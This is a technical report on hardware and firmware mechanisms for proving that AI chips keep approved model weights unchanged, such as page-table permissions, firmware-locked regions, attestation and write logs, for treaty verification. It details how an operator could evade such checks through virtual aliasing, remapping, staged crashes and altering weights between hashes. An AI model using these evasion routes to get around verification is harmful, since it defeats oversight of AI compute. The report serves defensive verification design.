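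AMD's Linux driver, amdgpu, uses the opposite convention. Its page table entries have a readable bit (bit 5) and a writeable bit (bit 6), and the driver makes a page read-only by leaving the writeable bit at zero. Intel's graphics chips also have a read-only bit, but according to Bloomfield, in *drm/i915/gtt*, the GPU discards writes to such pages. This protects the data as well as a fault does, but the attempted write goes unreported.

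### Read-only memory in CUDA

An operator would normally protect its weights this way through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual Memory Management* guide, the program creates a physical allocation, reserves a range of virtual addresses, maps the allocation to the range, and then sets the access rights with cuMemSetAccess. Until it makes that call, any kernel that accesses the range crashes.

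CUDA defines a flag for read-only access, CU_MEM_ACCESS_FLAGS_PROT_READ, but it is unclear whether the flag works. In the forum thread *Introducing Low-Level GPU Virtual Memory Management*, a developer reported trying to give each GPU full access to its own memory and read-only access to its neighbours' memory. NVIDIA replied, in the early days of the interface, that the flag was "not currently implemented" and would return an error, but that support would come very soon. NVIDIA's current guide shows only a read-write example, and its reference page for the same functions doesn't settle the matter either, so a developer would have to test the flag on the specific chip and driver.

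The driver also makes little use of the hardware's protection itself. Guo and colleagues found that even the pages holding program code are writable on NVIDIA's GPUs, whereas on CPUs such pages have long been read-only. They ran most of their analysis on an RTX 3080, a consumer Ampere card whose page-table entries do have a read-only bit.

### Who can change a permission

A kernel running on the GPU can't lift the protection itself. In the same thread, NVIDIA explains that a running kernel can't map or unmap memory, because mapping calls have to go through the operating system, which manages the GPU's address space. A read-only page would therefore be an obstacle to a faulty or hostile kernel. Guo and colleagues overwrote a neural network's weights by exploiting programming errors in the software that ran it. In the worst cases, this reduced the network's accuracy to that of random guessing.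 If the weights had been on read-only pages, those writes would have faulted.

In a treaty case, the operator can have the driver clear the read-only bit after one check, then restore the approved weights and set the bit again before the next, all without attacking its own software. Zhu and colleagues (2017) showed how much power the driver has by making it map sensitive parts of the server's main memory into the address space of an unprivileged GPU program. They also ran malicious code on one of the GPU's auxiliary processors that read and wrote main memory. On current NVIDIA chips, signature checks on firmware are meant to stop an operator from running such code on those processors, but the operator still controls the driver.

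A hypervisor does not help the verifier, because the operator controls it too. Also, once the hypervisor has given a whole GPU to a virtual machine, the driver inside that machine sets up the GPU's page tables.

Querying the GPU's permissions doesn't solve the problem, because the CUDA call that returns an address's access rights gets them from the operator's driver. Even if trusted firmware read the page tables and signed what it found, the signature would cover only that moment. The driver could change the entries a millisecond later, so the TOCTOU gap would move from the weights to the page tables.

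### A second mapping and a changed mapping

Even if the verifier could be sure that one page-table entry stays read-only all day, there would still be two ways around this protection. Let P be a physical page that holds approved weights, and let the inference program read P at virtual address A, which the page table marks as read-only.

The driver can map a second address, B, to the same page P and make B writable. A kernel that writes to B changes the weights in P, even though the page-table entry for A is unchanged and still read-only. The inference program then reads the new weights at A.

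Alternatively, the driver can leave page P unchanged and map address A to another page, Q, which holds different weights. The new page-table entry can also be read-only.

| Situation | Where A leads | Contents of P | Weights the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest inference | P, read-only | approved | approved |
| Second mapping | P, read-only | altered | altered |
| Changed mapping | Q, read-only | approved | altered |

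Both are ordinary features of CUDA. NVIDIA calls the use of several addresses for one allocation "virtual aliasing" and specifies when a write through one address becomes visible through the others. A kernel that starts after the write has finished will read the new data, but one that was already running may not, even if it reads the address after the write is complete. A long-running hashing kernel could therefore read old data at A after another program had changed it through B. To catch the change reliably, the verifier would have to start a new hashing kernel for each check.

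The second address can be in a different page table, because one program can export an allocation to another, which maps it into its own address space with its own permissions. To rule out writable aliases, a verifier would have to examine the page table of every program on the chip, and those of other GPUs that can reach the chip's memory.

Changing a mapping is also much quicker than overwriting the weights. In Pascal's format, a 32 GB model on 2 MB pages takes up about 15,300 entries of 16 bytes each. Redirecting the whole model to a second copy in HBM means rewriting 244 KB of page table, whereas copying the weights means moving 32 GB. A single eight-byte entry in the second table covers 256 GB of virtual addresses, so a driver that has prepared an alternative set of lower tables can redirect the entire model by changing that entry and clearing the old translations from the TLBs.

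*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes a similar technique, used on a real inference server to defend against thieves who copy the raw contents of HBM. The software periodically uses CUDA's own mapping calls to shuffle the physical pages behind the weights while keeping the virtual addresses the same. The inference program needs no changes and produces the same output. On an L40S, an NVIDIA GPU with about 46 GB of memory, a shuffle took 1.58 seconds for a model with 8 billion weights and 1.61 seconds for one with 14 billion. Across two GPUs it took up to 2.95 seconds.

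Jain and colleagues call the overhead negligible if the shuffle happens once every 1,000 inference steps, but that may be optimistic for text generation. An L40S needs at least 18 milliseconds to read the smaller model's roughly 16 GB of weights, so 1,000 short steps may take only about 20 seconds. If inference stops for the whole shuffle, the overhead could be close to 8 percent. It would barely affect a cheating operator, though, who needs to change the mapping only once at the start of a secret job and once at the end.

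Jain and colleagues trust the operator's software and distrust everyone else, whereas a verifier can't trust the operator's software. An operator who can move pages to hide weights from a thief would also be able to hide them from an inspector.

### Redirection attacks on kernel monitors

Security researchers ran into this problem on CPUs more than a decade ago. Some had proposed protecting the kernel, the core of an operating system, with a monitor on a separate processor, where malware on the main processor couldn't switch it off. The monitor would watch the physical memory that held important kernel data. Jang, Lee and colleagues showed in *ATRA* (2014) that malware could evade such a monitor completely by redirecting the kernel's memory accesses to a region the monitor doesn't watch. The original data can stay in place, so the monitor finds nothing wrong with it.

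A monitor that watched a fixed physical range of HBM would have the same weakness. It could correctly report that the approved weights were unchanged while the inference software used others. To detect this, the monitor would have to translate the software's addresses itself, starting from the pointer to the top-level page table. In NVIDIA's reference for its Volta chips, that pointer is a field in a small block of memory called the instance block. The driver can switch to a different set of page tables by changing the pointer, so the monitor would have to watch the instance blocks as well. It would also have to ensure that the TLBs held no older translations, since the chip checks the TLBs before the page tables.

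A monitor that tracks every write to P can show whether the bytes in P have changed, whatever the page tables contain. But evidence that the model used P has to include the address translation.

### Writes that go around the program's page table

A read-only permission in a GPU page-table entry restricts only the accesses that use that entry. Writes that reach HBM by other routes are subject to different permissions, or to none.

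| Source of the write | Permissions that apply | Would a read-only entry for A stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel in the same program | The program's page table | Yes, unless it uses another address |
| Kernel in another program | That program's page table | No |
| Copy engine | The program's page table, or none if the driver supplies physical addresses | Only when it uses address A |
| Host processor over PCIe | A separate page table for the window, or none | No |
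| Network card | The mapping of the window and the card's own access flags | No |
| Neighbouring GPU | The neighbour's page table | No |
| Control processor on the GPU | Set by its firmware and configuration | Not reliably |

Marking the weights as read-only in GPU 1's page table doesn't restrict writes from GPU 2, because the entry that governs those writes is in GPU 2's page table. In Pascal's format, an entry can point to the GPU's own memory, the server's main memory or the memory of one of up to eight other GPUs. An address that GPU 1 uses for the weights therefore may not lead to GPU 1's own HBM.

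Network cards follow the access flags that software sets when it registers GPU memory with the card. In the forum post *What's the proper memory region access flags for GPUDirect RDMA?*, a developer describes registering memory on an A100 so that a card could send its contents to another machine. The card only had to read the memory, but the data arrived correctly only when the card also had write permission. Otherwise, the other machine received zeros. This is a single report and may reflect some other fault in the setup, but it suggests how an honest operator might end up giving a card write access to model weights.

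Researchers have long accessed GPU memory from the host. Guo and colleagues used DMA to copy out its contents and then reconstructed the page tables from the copy. Because the page tables are stored in that memory, anyone who can write to it from outside can edit them without calling the driver's mapping functions. Errors in the memory cells can also flip bits in a page table without any write.

### Taking the page tables away from the driver

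The obvious repair is to let only a trusted component change the page tables. CPUs offer two models for this.

Hypervisors use a second level of page tables. The operating system in a virtual machine translates a program's address to what it treats as a physical address, and the processor translates that address again using a table that only the hypervisor can change. If the hypervisor marks P as read-only in this table, writes through A and B both fault, because both pass through the hypervisor's entry for P. The second level therefore stops accesses from inside the virtual machine from using a second mapping to get around the write protection.

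It doesn't stop the operating system from pointing A at Q, because that change is made in the first-level tables. *Intel VT-rp* (tandasat, 2023) explains this remapping attack and Intel's response, a processor feature called hypervisor-managed linear address translation. For addresses that the hypervisor selects, the processor uses first-level tables that the hypervisor controls, so the operating system can no longer redirect those addresses.

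The other model keeps a single level of page tables and has a protected monitor check every change to them. Samsung has used this approach in its Galaxy phones under the name Real-time Kernel Protection. The kernel can't write to its own page tables and must request each change from the monitor, which rejects any that break the rules. On an AI chip, the rules could simply be that no program may have a writable mapping to a page in the weight region, and that the virtual addresses declared for the weights may lead only to that region. An authorised write, such as loading another approved model, would need a procedure for suspending the rules and hashing the new weights before inference resumes.

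Such a guard would probably slow inference very little. Jain and colleagues note that inference servers load the weights once and leave them in place, and that PyTorch reserves large blocks of memory early to avoid repeated requests to the GPU. An 80 GB chip has about 38,000 pages of 2 MB. If checking each page took 10 microseconds, which is only a guess, mapping the entire memory would take an extra 0.4 seconds, and after that the guard would have little to do. A second level of tables, by contrast, would add work at every TLB miss for as long as the model ran. No one seems to have measured either method on a chip running a large model under rules like these.

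As of October 2026, no AI chip on the market appears to offer a verifier this kind of control. GPU makers provide ways to divide a chip's memory among virtual machines, but the server's owner, who here is the operator, sets up the divisions. NVIDIA's signed firmware would be a natural place for a guard. The driver would send its mapping requests to the GPU System Processor, which would check them and write the page-table entries itself.

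New firmware alone might not be enough. The page tables and instance blocks are in ordinary GPU memory, which the copy engines and the host can access, so the firmware would need a way to stop every other component from writing to those physical pages. If the chip had a mechanism for this, the firmware could also use it to protect the weights directly.

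## Memory regions locked by firmware or hardware

NVIDIA's GPUs already have a physical memory range that the operator's driver cannot write to. It protects the chip's firmware and takes up a fraction of a percent of HBM. A lock for weights would have to cover several hundred times as much memory and still let compute kernels read it.

### NVIDIA's write-protected region

NVIDIA calls this range WPR2, for write-protected region. On chips up to the Ampere generation, a firmware program named FWSEC creates it while the GPU starts. FWSEC sits in the graphics card's ROM. The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* page describes how one of its commands, FRTS, carves the region out of GPU memory to hold data for power management. (The A100 skips this command because its FRTS region has a size of zero.)

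Code on the GPU's control processors runs at one of three privilege levels. Heavy-secure code, the most trusted, can access almost everything on the chip once the hardware has checked its signature. Light-secure and non-secure code have fewer rights. According to the Linux kernel documentation, only heavy-secure code can set up a write-protected region, which rules out both light-secure code and the host processor. The driver proposes an address and a size, but NVIDIA's signed code sets the boundaries.

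The same documentation says that only heavy-secure code can access WPR2 afterwards, but this can't be the whole rule. *Compute layout of more framebuffer regions required for GSP* (Courbot, 2025), a patch for the Linux driver Nova, places the firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP) and its working memory inside WPR2, and on Ampere chips that firmware runs in light-secure mode. The hardware must therefore let at least one less privileged processor use the region. The exact rules matter because an inference kernel reads the weights on every pass, so a region closed to ordinary kernels couldn't be used for weights, however well it blocked writes.

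WPR2 is also small. Most of it is the GSP's working memory, and Courbot's patch gives a formula for the size. Hubbard (2026), in *Hopper/Blackwell: larger WPR2 (GSP) heap*, supplies the value for newer chips. For an H100 with 80 GB the sum is

22 + 14 + 96 + 8 = 140 MiB

where 22 MiB is for the GSP's operating system, 14 for starting up, 96 for one client program, and 8 for managing the memory (96 KiB per gigabyte, rounded up). A model that takes up 64 GB needs more than 400 times as much. Servers that divide one GPU among many virtual machines need a larger region. Wang (2026), in *Reserve a larger GSP WPR2 heap when vGPU is enabled*, proposes 1,370 MB for 48 of them, which is still only a 45th of the model. Wang also explains why the driver has to choose the size in advance: the hardware locks the region after boot, and nothing can resize it while the GPU runs.

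Size may not be the main obstacle, because the chip marks the region by its two boundary addresses, and comparing an address with them takes the same work whether they are 140 MiB or 64 GB apart.

### How the region is created and released on newer chips

The boot sequence is simpler on Hopper, the H100's generation. On an Ampere chip, the driver must load several pieces of signed firmware onto two control processors in the right order. On Hopper and Blackwell chips, a separate Foundation Security Processor (FSP) does most of this work. It runs from read-only memory inside the GPU and starts as soon as the chip has power, before the driver loads.

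The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* page lists the steps. The driver waits for the FSP to finish its own start-up and then sends it a single message. This contains the location of the next piece of firmware, its hash, a public key and a signature, along with the position and size of the FRTS region. The FSP checks the signature and starts the firmware, which in turn checks and starts the GSP's. (A key supplied by the driver proves nothing by itself, so the FSP presumably compares it with something fixed in the chip.)

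A lock for weights could divide the work the same way. The operator's driver would propose a range, and code that the operator can't change would check and lock it.

The driver also decides when to release WPR2. On chips up to the Ada generation, it shuts down the GSP, then loads a signed program called the Booter Unloader onto the SEC2 security processor. *Run Booter Unloader and FWSEC-SB upon unbinding* (Courbot, 2026) has the driver then read the region's upper boundary to confirm that it is zero. If the driver can't prepare the unloading programs, someone has to reset the GPU before a driver can use it again. On Hopper and Blackwell, the GSP does most of this work itself, and in Courtney's patch *Add non-sec2 unload path* (2026) the driver only has to wait up to five seconds for the GSP to halt.

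The operator can't write to WPR2 but can have NVIDIA's firmware remove the region at any time. Removal is harmless when the region holds firmware, because the chip checks the firmware's signatures again at the next start. If the region held weights, removal would reopen the TOCTOU gap unless the verifier learned of every removal.

### A range lock that only a reset can open

Apple's *Operating system integrity* page describes a simpler lock in its processors, Kernel Integrity Protection, which protects the kernel, the core of the operating system, from malware. The boot program loads the kernel into a region of physical memory, and once start-up is complete, the memory controller denies all writes to that region. The chip also locks the settings that define the region, so software can't switch the protection off. Apple protects the firmware of its other processors, such as the motion coprocessor,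 in much the same way.

Siguza (2018), in *KTRR*, worked out how Apple's A10 chip locks a region of memory. The memory controller has start, end and lock fields, and writing to the lock field freezes all three. The boot program fills in start and end. The kernel sets the lock after it has initialised some data inside the region and flushed the processor's caches so that pending writes reach memory.

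The region in Siguza's example covers about 32 MB, but the design would also work for a much larger one. The start and end fields count 16 KB pages. An 80 GB memory has about 4.9 million such pages, so 23 bits would be enough for each field.

Siguza also lists other conditions the lock needs to protect a running kernel, and three of them apply to weights. The lock must be in place before an attacker can run code. To prevent remapping, the page tables that lead to the region must be inside it, and the pointer to the top-level table must be fixed. The only public bypass at the time was possible because Apple forgot to put a structure with the kernel's memory addresses inside the region. An attacker could use that structure to take control when the processor woke from sleep.

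The first condition is the hardest to meet on an AI chip. Apple's boot program and kernel run before any app, and Apple wrote both. On an inference server, the operator's software is already running when the weights arrive, so the lock has to work even though nothing that ran before it can be trusted.

Kernels can read a new value from a GPU's cache before it reaches HBM, so a lock in the memory controller alone would act too late. The chip would have to reject the write before it reached the cache. The name of WPR2's boundary register places it in the memory management unit, but this is only weak evidence that NVIDIA checks addresses that early.

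Neither design stops changes that happen without a write. Siguza suggests that an attacker might be able to alter the locked region by disturbing the chip's voltage or by using rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory.

### What confidential mode protects and measures

NVIDIA's confidential mode protects far more memory than WPR2 covers. One firewall keeps the host out of the protected region, and a second, on NVLink, blocks neighbouring GPUs. Programs inside the region work on unencrypted data at full speed. Incoming data has to pass through bounce buffers, which are shared pages of main memory that hold only encrypted and signed data. The GPU's copy engines fetch the data from these buffers and check it before writing it to the protected region.

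*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that the mode disables the chip's debugging port. It also blocks all access to a tenant's data through the server's management controller, a small computer that technicians use for remote maintenance. On servers with eight Hopper GPUs, data still travels unencrypted between the GPUs over NVLink. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic.

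NVIDIA therefore has a small region that almost no one can access and a large one that the tenant's own kernels can still write to. To lock weights, a region would need to be as large as the second, block writes as strictly as the first, and let kernels read it.

Nertney and Mandakolathur state that hardware prevents any change to the GPU's firmware between loading and the next reset. Assuming the hardware works as described, a verifier who knows which firmware the GPU loaded also knows which firmware it is running now, but has no such guarantee for the weights.

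The GPU's attestation report leaves out the weights, but the server's main processor produces a second report that can cover more. *C8s* (2026) describes a confidential version of Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs across many servers. In this version, the processor signs a digest of the virtual machine's firmware, operating system and deployed workload, while the GPU's report shows that the GPU is in confidential mode. NVIDIA's attestation service checks both reports together before the workload receives any secrets, such as decryption keys.

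A verifier could use this on today's chips to approve a complete virtual machine that contains the driver, the inference software and a program to hash the weights, but no training code and no way for the operator to log in. If the operator changed any part of the virtual machine, the digest would change too. Fixing the tenant's software in this way weakens Section 1's objection that the operator is also the tenant.

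The report still covers only one moment. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes it as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. If the operator later exploits a programming error to take over the virtual machine, that measurement stays valid. The approved software would include an operating system, a GPU driver and an inference server, which is a lot of code to keep free of such errors. The virtual machine's isolation can also fail. Gu and colleagues cite a long list of flaws found in both AMD's and Intel's versions, and they warn that a compromised virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection too. In a treaty case, the likely attacker also has physical access to the server, which is in its own building.

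### A lock for weights, step by step

No manufacturer appears to ship a lock for model weights, so this section analyzes how one could work, using existing parts where possible.

After loading the weights, the firmware should either lock the memory before hashing them, or stop every other component from writing to it until both steps are done. If the firmware hashed the weights first without blocking writes, the operator could overwrite them before the lock was set, and a few hundredths of a second would be enough. If the hash is correct, the firmware signs a statement covering both the hash and the lock; otherwise, it removes the lock and signs nothing.

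| Step | What existing firmware does | What a signed update might add | What may need new silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Lets the driver put weights anywhere | Reserve a physical range for them | Nothing |
| Lock | Locks a small region for firmware at boot | Use the same hardware for weights, if kernels can be allowed to read | A range that everyone can read and no one can write |
| Hash | Checks firmware signatures | Run a signed hashing kernel on physical addresses while other work waits | A dedicated hashing unit, for speed |
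| Attest | Signs hashes of firmware and settings | Add the weights' hash and the state of the lock | Nothing |
| Serve | Lets kernels write to weights | Refuse requests to map the range as writable | Rejection of writes from every source, before the cache |
| Unlock | Releases WPR2 at the driver's request | Pause kernels and record the event | Storage for the record that survives a power cut |

The loading step is mostly a matter of software. PyTorch scatters tensors across memory, but a lock that covers a single address range needs them side by side. An inference server could reserve one large block at startup and put all the weights there. Alternatively, the chip could keep one bit for each 2 MB page to record whether it is locked. For 80 GB of memory, this takes about 38,000 bits, or less than 5 KB.

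The control processors are probably too slow to compute the hash. If one could hash 100 MB per second, which is only a guess, 64 GB would take almost 11 minutes. The GPU's cores would need about 0.7 seconds at the 89 GB per second inferred from *Sentry*. The firmware could therefore start a hashing kernel signed by NVIDIA, give it the physical memory range directly, and keep the operator's kernels off the chip until it finishes. Since nothing else runs and the lock is already set, the operator can't move altered data out of the way during hashing.

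The statement that the chip signs could have this form:

R = Sign_K(nonce || root || start || end || session || version)

Here root is the root hash of the weights, start and end mark the locked range, and version identifies the firmware. Finally, session is a random number that the firmware generates each time it sets the lock and erases when the lock opens.

The session number covers the time between checks. Suppose the verifier requests a report at noon and another at one o'clock, and both contain the same root and session number. The lock can't have opened in between, because the firmware would have drawn a new number when the lock closed again. The weights were therefore the same for the whole hour, and the chip had to hash them only once. The verifier could request one report a day and still have evidence covering the whole day. A reset also ends the session, so this part of the scheme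 does not need a counter that survives a power cut.

How much of this would run on today's chips depends on whether their hardware can enforce the lock. Without new hardware, a signed firmware update could add the hash and the session to the attestation report and have the GSP refuse some of the driver's requests. But programs can submit transfers to the copy engines without involving the GSP, and ordinary kernels write to memory without a firmware check. Unless hardware rejects these writes, the report would certify a lock that covers only some of the write paths. Only NVIDIA knows whether the circuits behind WPR2 or the protected region can be set to allow reads and block writes. If they can, a signed update might be enough to add the lock to existing H100s; otherwise, it would require a new chip.

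An update would also have to rule out the old firmware, which carries a valid signature but has no lock. NVIDIA lists firmware revocation among the features it added in the Turing and Ampere generations. Even without it, the verifier could reject any report with an older version number. (Who would approve the new firmware is a question of governance more than of chip design.)

### Authorised writes while a model is in service

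Commercial servers have several reasons to change the contents of the weight region, and each change requires unlocking it. Locking the region would be easy on a server that ran one model for months.

The simplest case is a switch to another approved model. Loading 64 GB over PCIe takes at least a second, and the new hash adds about 0.7 seconds. Hashing takes 0.02 percent of the chip's time at one switch an hour and 1.2 percent at one a minute. A lock that opened only at a reset, like Apple's, would use much more time. If restarting the GPU and the inference software takes two minutes, which is again a guess, hourly switches use 3.3 percent of the time and a switch every ten minutes uses 20 percent. An unlock command that the firmware records is clearly the better design for a busy server.

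Load balancing can cause more frequent writes. Many large models now use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Some experts are busier than others, so the software copies the busy ones to additional chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave every ten minutes as an example of how often it rearranges experts when serving its V3 model. At that rate, each chip involved would receive 144 authorised writes a day.

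These writes move approved weights to a different place without changing them. A Merkle tree that covers every expert separately can allow this, because the firmware can check a newly arrived expert against the same approved root. If each expert's memory had its own lock, the chip would unlock only the part that changes. Hashing 4 GB of new experts takes about 0.05 seconds. With a single lock around the entire region, the chip would have to hash everything again, which at this frequency would still take only about 0.1 percent of its time. The pause may be the bigger problem, since every user's request on that chip would wait for most of a second.

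Locking works less well with offloading. When a model is too large for HBM, some programs keep part of it in main memory and copy each layer into HBM just before using it, so the same area of HBM receives different weights many times a second. At PCIe's nominal 64 GB per second, a new 1 GB layer could arrive about every 16 milliseconds. A lock that opened and closed for every layer would add little protection beyond hashing the weights as they load. Operators of large inference servers already have reason to avoid offloading, because the PCIe link is some 50 times slower than HBM, so a treaty could probably prohibit it without burdening them much.

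Some offloading is automatic. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe NVIDIA's unified virtual memory, which moves pages between main memory and the GPU depending on which processor needs them. The inference software would have to keep weights out of this system, or the driver might try to move a locked page.

Adapters change the weights themselves. An adapter is a small set of additional numbers that adjusts a model for a particular task. For a table of weights W, it usually consists of two narrow tables A and B, and merging it means replacing W with

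W′ = W + BA

Merging an adapter BA into the weights W changes their hash, so the verifier would have to approve every merged version. If the software later subtracts BA to remove the adapter, rounding errors usually leave some weights slightly different from the originals. A single wrong bit makes the hash check fail, so the operator has to reload the original weights instead. The operator can avoid both merging and reloading by keeping the adapter separate and computing y = Wx + B(Ax). This leaves W locked but puts part of the model outside the weight region.

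A crash can release a lock without authorization or leave it in place when it should be released. In the forum thread *Nvidia-smi No devices were found Cannot initialize GSP firmware RM*, a user describes a Blackwell workstation GPU on which the locked memory region WPR2 stayed in place after a virtual machine was forcibly shut down. The next virtual machine could not start the GPU. Resetting the card over the bus and changing its power state did not clear the region, but rebooting the whole server did. The problem did not occur after an orderly shutdown. This is one user's report on one model of card, but it shows that "locked until reset" depends on the kind of reset. A lock on weights that survived crashes this way would be safe for the verifier, but the operator might have to reboot the whole server after a crash.

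The opposite failure, in which a reset opens the lock, matters more to the verifier because an operator can stage a crash whenever it wants to train, then reload the approved weights and report the crash as an accident. The session number shows that the lock opened, but not what the chip did while it was open.

One remedy is for the firmware to refuse to run the operator's kernels while the lock is open. After a reset or an unlock command, the chip would accept only the transfers that load the weights and the signed kernel that hashes them. NVIDIA already has a similar rule in confidential mode, where CUDA programs can run only after attestation succeeds. The operator would then gain nothing from a staged crash, because the chip would not run its kernels again until an approved model was locked in memory. Honest crashes would also be easier to report, since the verifier would not need to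 judge each explanation. The rule does not prevent training on a second copy of the weights in the unlocked part of HBM.

### Chips with fixed weights

Designers can build the weights into a chip as read-only memory or as a pattern of wiring, which fixes their values before the chip leaves the factory. No kernel, driver or firmware can change them afterwards, so these weights need no rules for authorised writes.

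Taalas, a start-up, announced a chip of this kind in February 2026. It contains Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The chip also has writable memory for each conversation's working data and for adapters.

Even this chip does not completely fix the model, because an operator could train an adapter on other hardware and load it. But far less memory is left to protect. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter with 16 rows in A and 16 columns in B has about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8 percent of the table's 16.8 million. The firmware could lock the adapter's memory or hash it very often.

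Replacing the model means replacing the chip. Taalas has estimated that it can turn a new model into hardware in about two months, which is fast for chip production but much slower than the second or so an H100 needs to load new weights. Each chip also holds only 8 billion weights, so a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips, none of which could run any other model. An operator that expects to change models every few months would probably not accept this, but the inflexibility would suit a treaty that freezes the set of permitted models.

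The verifier would still have to confirm which model the chip contains. It could inspect the design and track the chips from the factory, or send test inputs and compare the outputs with those of a reference copy. After that, it would not need to check the built-in weights again unless someone could swap the chip.

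## Logs of writes to the weight region

Write protection has to be turned off every time the operator loads another approved model. A write log leaves the weight region writable and uses hardware to keep a protected record of when something wrote to it. If nothing has written to the region since its hash last matched that of the approved weights, those weights have been there since that check. The most fully worked-out design is RATA (Remote Attestation with TOCTOU Avoidance), a small circuit that De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon built for microcontrollers.

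### The TOCTOU security game

Cryptographers often define security as a game that an attacker should be unable to win. In this game, the challenger picks a start time t₀. The attacker gets full control of the device's software and may run the attestation code as often as it likes. At a later time t_att, the attacker receives a fresh challenge Chal and has to return a response H. It wins if

Verify(H, Chal, M) = 1 and AR(t) ≠ M for some t with t₀ ≤ t ≤ t_att

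where M is the content that the verifier expects and AR(t) is what the attested memory held at time t. In other words, the attacker wins if the verifier accepts the memory even though it was wrong at some moment since t₀. A design is TOCTOU-secure if the chance of winning becomes negligible as the secret key gets longer.

In the treaty case, AR is the weight region, M is the approved model, and t₀ could be the time of the last report. Hashing at intervals is not secure in this game, because an operator can make and undo a change between two hashes.

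### A record stamped by a clock

One version of the circuit, RATA_A, needs a clock that software on the device can read but not set, and that agrees with the verifier's clock. On these microcontrollers, only the processor and the DMA controller can write to memory. The circuit watches the signals of both and detects a change to a memory region R when

Mod(R) = (W_en ∧ D_addr ∈ R) ∨ (DMA_en ∧ DMA_addr ∈ R)

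Here W_en is on while the processor writes, DMA_en is on while the DMA controller accesses memory, and the two addresses give the locations of those accesses. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

The record is a 64-bit field called LMT, for latest modification time. The circuit enforces two rules in every clock cycle:

Mod(LMT) → reset

Mod(AR) ↔ set_LMT

The circuit copies the current time into LMT if and only if something writes to the attested memory. Software cannot edit this record, because any attempt to write to LMT immediately resets the device.

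LMT, the time of the last write to the weights, is part of the attested memory that the response H covers, so the attacker cannot report an older time. The verifier accepts if H is correct and LMT is earlier than t₀. Suppose t₀ is 12:00, and the operator trains the model at 12:20 and restores the approved weights at 12:50. The hash at 1:00 matches, but the verifier rejects the response because restoring the weights was also a write, which set LMT to 12:50.

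### A stored challenge instead of a clock

Small devices rarely have a trustworthy clock, so RATA_B uses the verifier's challenges in place of timestamps. After a write to the attested memory, the circuit copies the challenge from the next attestation request into LMT before the device computes the response. If there has been no write, LMT keeps its old value.

Suppose a device loads its software on Monday and then answers challenge c₁, which leaves c₁ in LMT. On Tuesday the verifier sends c₂. The response still contains c₁ if nothing has written to the memory since Monday's report, and contains c₂ if something has. The verifier does not learn when the write happened.

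The device has to check that each request comes from the verifier. Otherwise an attacker could alter the memory, restore it, and replay c₁ to put the old value back into LMT. Challenges must also never repeat. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon built RATA on VRASED, an attestation system that uses an increasing counter as the challenge and rejects any value that isn't higher than the last one it accepted.

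De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon warn that an attacker could defeat an apparently simpler design, a single "dirty bit" that turns on after a write, within two requests, even if both are genuine. On an AI chip, for example, the operator could change the weights, restore them, and let the next report, which shows the bit on, get lost on the network. If each report clears the bit, the second report looks clean. A stored challenge prevents this because LMT now contains c₂ and no later request can bring back c₁.

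### What the proof covers and what the circuit costs

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon used a model checker, a program that examines every state a circuit can reach, to verify that their hardware designs for RATA always obey the rules. This took less than a second for each version. They then proved by hand that anyone who could win the game against such a circuit could also forge VRASED's responses, which earlier work had shown to be infeasible.

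The proof assumes that the address signals always show where a write goes and that no DMA transfer can happen without DMA_en. These assumptions are easy to accept for a microcontroller with public documentation and two sources of writes, but harder for an H100, where the known list of components that can write to HBM may be incomplete. The circuit would still be simple enough to verify. The proof also excludes attackers who tamper with the hardware.

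The overhead is low. RATA_A and VRASED together add 1.4 percent to both the microcontroller's logic and its registers. RATA_B adds 3.8 percent to the logic and 4.8 percent to the registers. Neither version of RATA slows down the device.

Attestation gets faster in most cases. Once the verifier has checked the full memory, the device only needs to attest the record, which is 32 bytes in RATA_B, so the time for a report no longer grows with the size of the memory. On the microcontroller, this was about ten times faster than attesting 4 KB. A GPU would save far more time. Hashing 64 GB takes about 0.7 seconds at the speed inferred earlier from *Sentry*, and each later report would be a signature over a few dozen bytes until the next write.

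A log would also let inference continue during a full hash. If the chip reads the log just before and just after the hash and finds no change, nothing was written to the weight region in between, so the operator can't have moved altered data to keep it from being hashed.

### Bus monitors for operating systems

Detecting writes in hardware predates RATA and comes from research on rootkits, malware that alters an operating system's kernel. Early hardware monitors copied the kernel's memory at intervals and hashed the copy, so a rootkit could escape detection by undoing its changes before the next copy. Moon (2017), in *Hardware Techniques against Memory Corruption Attacks*, describes Vigilare, a separate small computer that monitors the memory bus instead. It checks the address of each write against the parts of the kernel that should never change, which totaled less than 1 MB. Moon reports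 that it detects all changes to these parts, including those the attacker immediately undoes.

*KI-Mon* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2013) extended the method to kernel data that also changes in normal operation. Its monitor checks the new value as well as the address. It ignores writes whose values are listed as harmless and puts the rest in a 16-entry buffer, which the monitor's own processor examines. When the kernel loads a new module, for example, the monitor fetches the module's code and hashes it. A similar rule on an AI chip could start a hash of the weights after each write instead of at fixed or random times.

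Lee and colleagues compared KI-Mon with a monitor that only takes snapshots. Taking snapshots less than a millisecond apart reduced the monitored computer's available memory bandwidth by over 20 percent. The researchers also repeatedly ran an attack in which a malicious module removes itself from the kernel's list of modules as soon as it loads. The snapshot monitor caught at most about 70 percent of these attacks, and KI-Mon caught all of them.

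Such results depend on knowing which data should stay constant. According to the 2023 survey *Kernel-level Rootkit Detection, Prevention and Behavior Profiling*, monitors that watch for writes to fixed regions miss attacks on data that the kernel itself changes. Model weights are easier to monitor because, unlike the rest of HBM, they stay fixed during inference.

*Co-processor-based Behavior Monitoring* (2018) concludes that every event-driven monitor design it compares, including its own, requires a new hardware component or a change to an existing one.

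### Where the monitor would sit on a GPU

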